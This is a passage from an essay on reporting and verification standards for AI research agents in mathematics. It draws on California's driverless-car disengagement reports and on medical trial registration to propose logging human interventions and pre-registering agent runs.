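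The rule also gave companies an incentive to discourage drivers from taking over early, because early takeovers make the test safer but worsen the company's figure. Counting interventions in a research agent's work creates the same incentive.

The reports were still useful, although their data could not be used to rank companies against each other. They gave the public a regular account of how much each company was testing and some description of what went wrong, which companies might otherwise have kept private. A trend within one company could also be informative if the company kept the same counting rule and tested on similar routes.

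Disengagement reports covered only testing, so they left out a growing share of driving once companies began to run commercial services. In April 2025, the DMV first proposed rules that would replace them with reports on more specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck. A sensor can record hard braking against a fixed threshold, so no one has to judge whether a driver needed to take over.

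### Registering medical trials

Medicine had a problem closer to that of automated mathematics, where the total number of attempts can go unreported. Drug companies and researchers could run several trials and publish only the successful ones, or measure ten outcomes in one trial and report only the one that improved.

Two reforms, trial registration and the flow diagram, addressed this. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient, and to name the main outcome they will measure. A 2007 US law also requires the organisations responsible for many trials to post the results on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. The flow diagram is part of CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that dates from 1996. Like a selection report, it shows how many people researchers considered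 for the trial, assigned to each treatment, lost during the trial and included in the final analysis.

Compliance has been mediocre. A 2020 Lancet study by Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Only 41% had met the one-year deadline, and 36% had still not posted results. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the regulator had not imposed any.

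Flow diagrams had a similar record. Sally Hopewell and colleagues examined 469 trial reports from 2009, 13 years after the CONSORT guidelines first appeared, and found a diagram in 56% of them. The share was 62% in journals that endorsed the guidelines and 29% in those that did not. Endorsement probably helped, though journals that endorse guidelines may also attract more careful authors.

Registration nevertheless seems to have changed what researchers publish. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of treatments or supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

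| When the results appeared | Trials | Trials with a significant benefit on the main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

The 25 later trials had registered their main outcome in advance. Twelve of them found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, and could have reported a success if their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

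The comparison does not prove that registration caused the whole drop. Standard treatment for heart disease improved over those decades, which left less room for a new drug to help. The sample is also small, at 55 trials from a single funder. But the 12 trials with benefits on other outcomes make the explanation convincing, because an unregistered study could have chosen one of those as its main outcome after seeing the results.

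### Applying the lessons to research agents

California's experience suggests that definitions should apply to raw events, before anybody decides which ones matter. A company reporting on a research agent would log every human message and approval word for word, then sort them into categories. If it left encouraging messages out of its count because they contained no science, a reader could add them back and recalculate. Apple's reports allowed this only because the company happened to change its rule partway through. The DAISY results suggest that each item also needs its own field, since researchers who had just read a list of what to include still left most of it out.

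A team would have to register before its first run. It would name the problems, the model, the version of the harness, the starting brief, the maximum number of runs and what would count as success. A company that registered 50 problems and announced one solution could not easily hide the other 49. Companies worried about rivals could register only a hash of the entry and reveal the text on publication.

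Registration suits planned tests better than exploration. Jarred Sumner asked Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and got a theorem about a neighbouring problem. Under a strict reading of the trial rules, that would count as a failed run with an interesting secondary outcome, which seems a poor description of good mathematics. A surprising theorem is much less likely to be due to chance than a surprising benefit in a drug trial, because a proof can be valid whether or not anyone planned it. Registration would still help readers assess the claim about the agent, since they could see what people had asked for and how many other requests had produced nothing. Teams should be able to change their plans, provided they record and date each change.

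Checking has been the weakest part of all these schemes. De Bie gave up after a week, SODA's committee had a great many papers to review, and the American regulator did not use its power to impose fines. Software can easily check whether a paper has a statement and whether every field contains an answer, and an arXiv editor who heard from De Bie promised to look further into whether papers had statements. Finding out whether the answers are true takes a person with access to the logs and enough time to read a sample of them. A company claiming autonomy could reasonably pay for that time, provided that the journal or another independent body chose the checker.

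If a researcher can lose a job offer by admitting that a model found the key lemma, penalties for incomplete disclosure may only lead researchers to hide the model's role more carefully. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* suggests judging a theorem on its correctness, novelty and significance, while still requiring authors to be open about how they got it. Hiring committees would have to adopt that standard as well as journals, and they may be slower to do so, because they are trying to predict what a person will do next and can learn little about that from a lemma an AI found.
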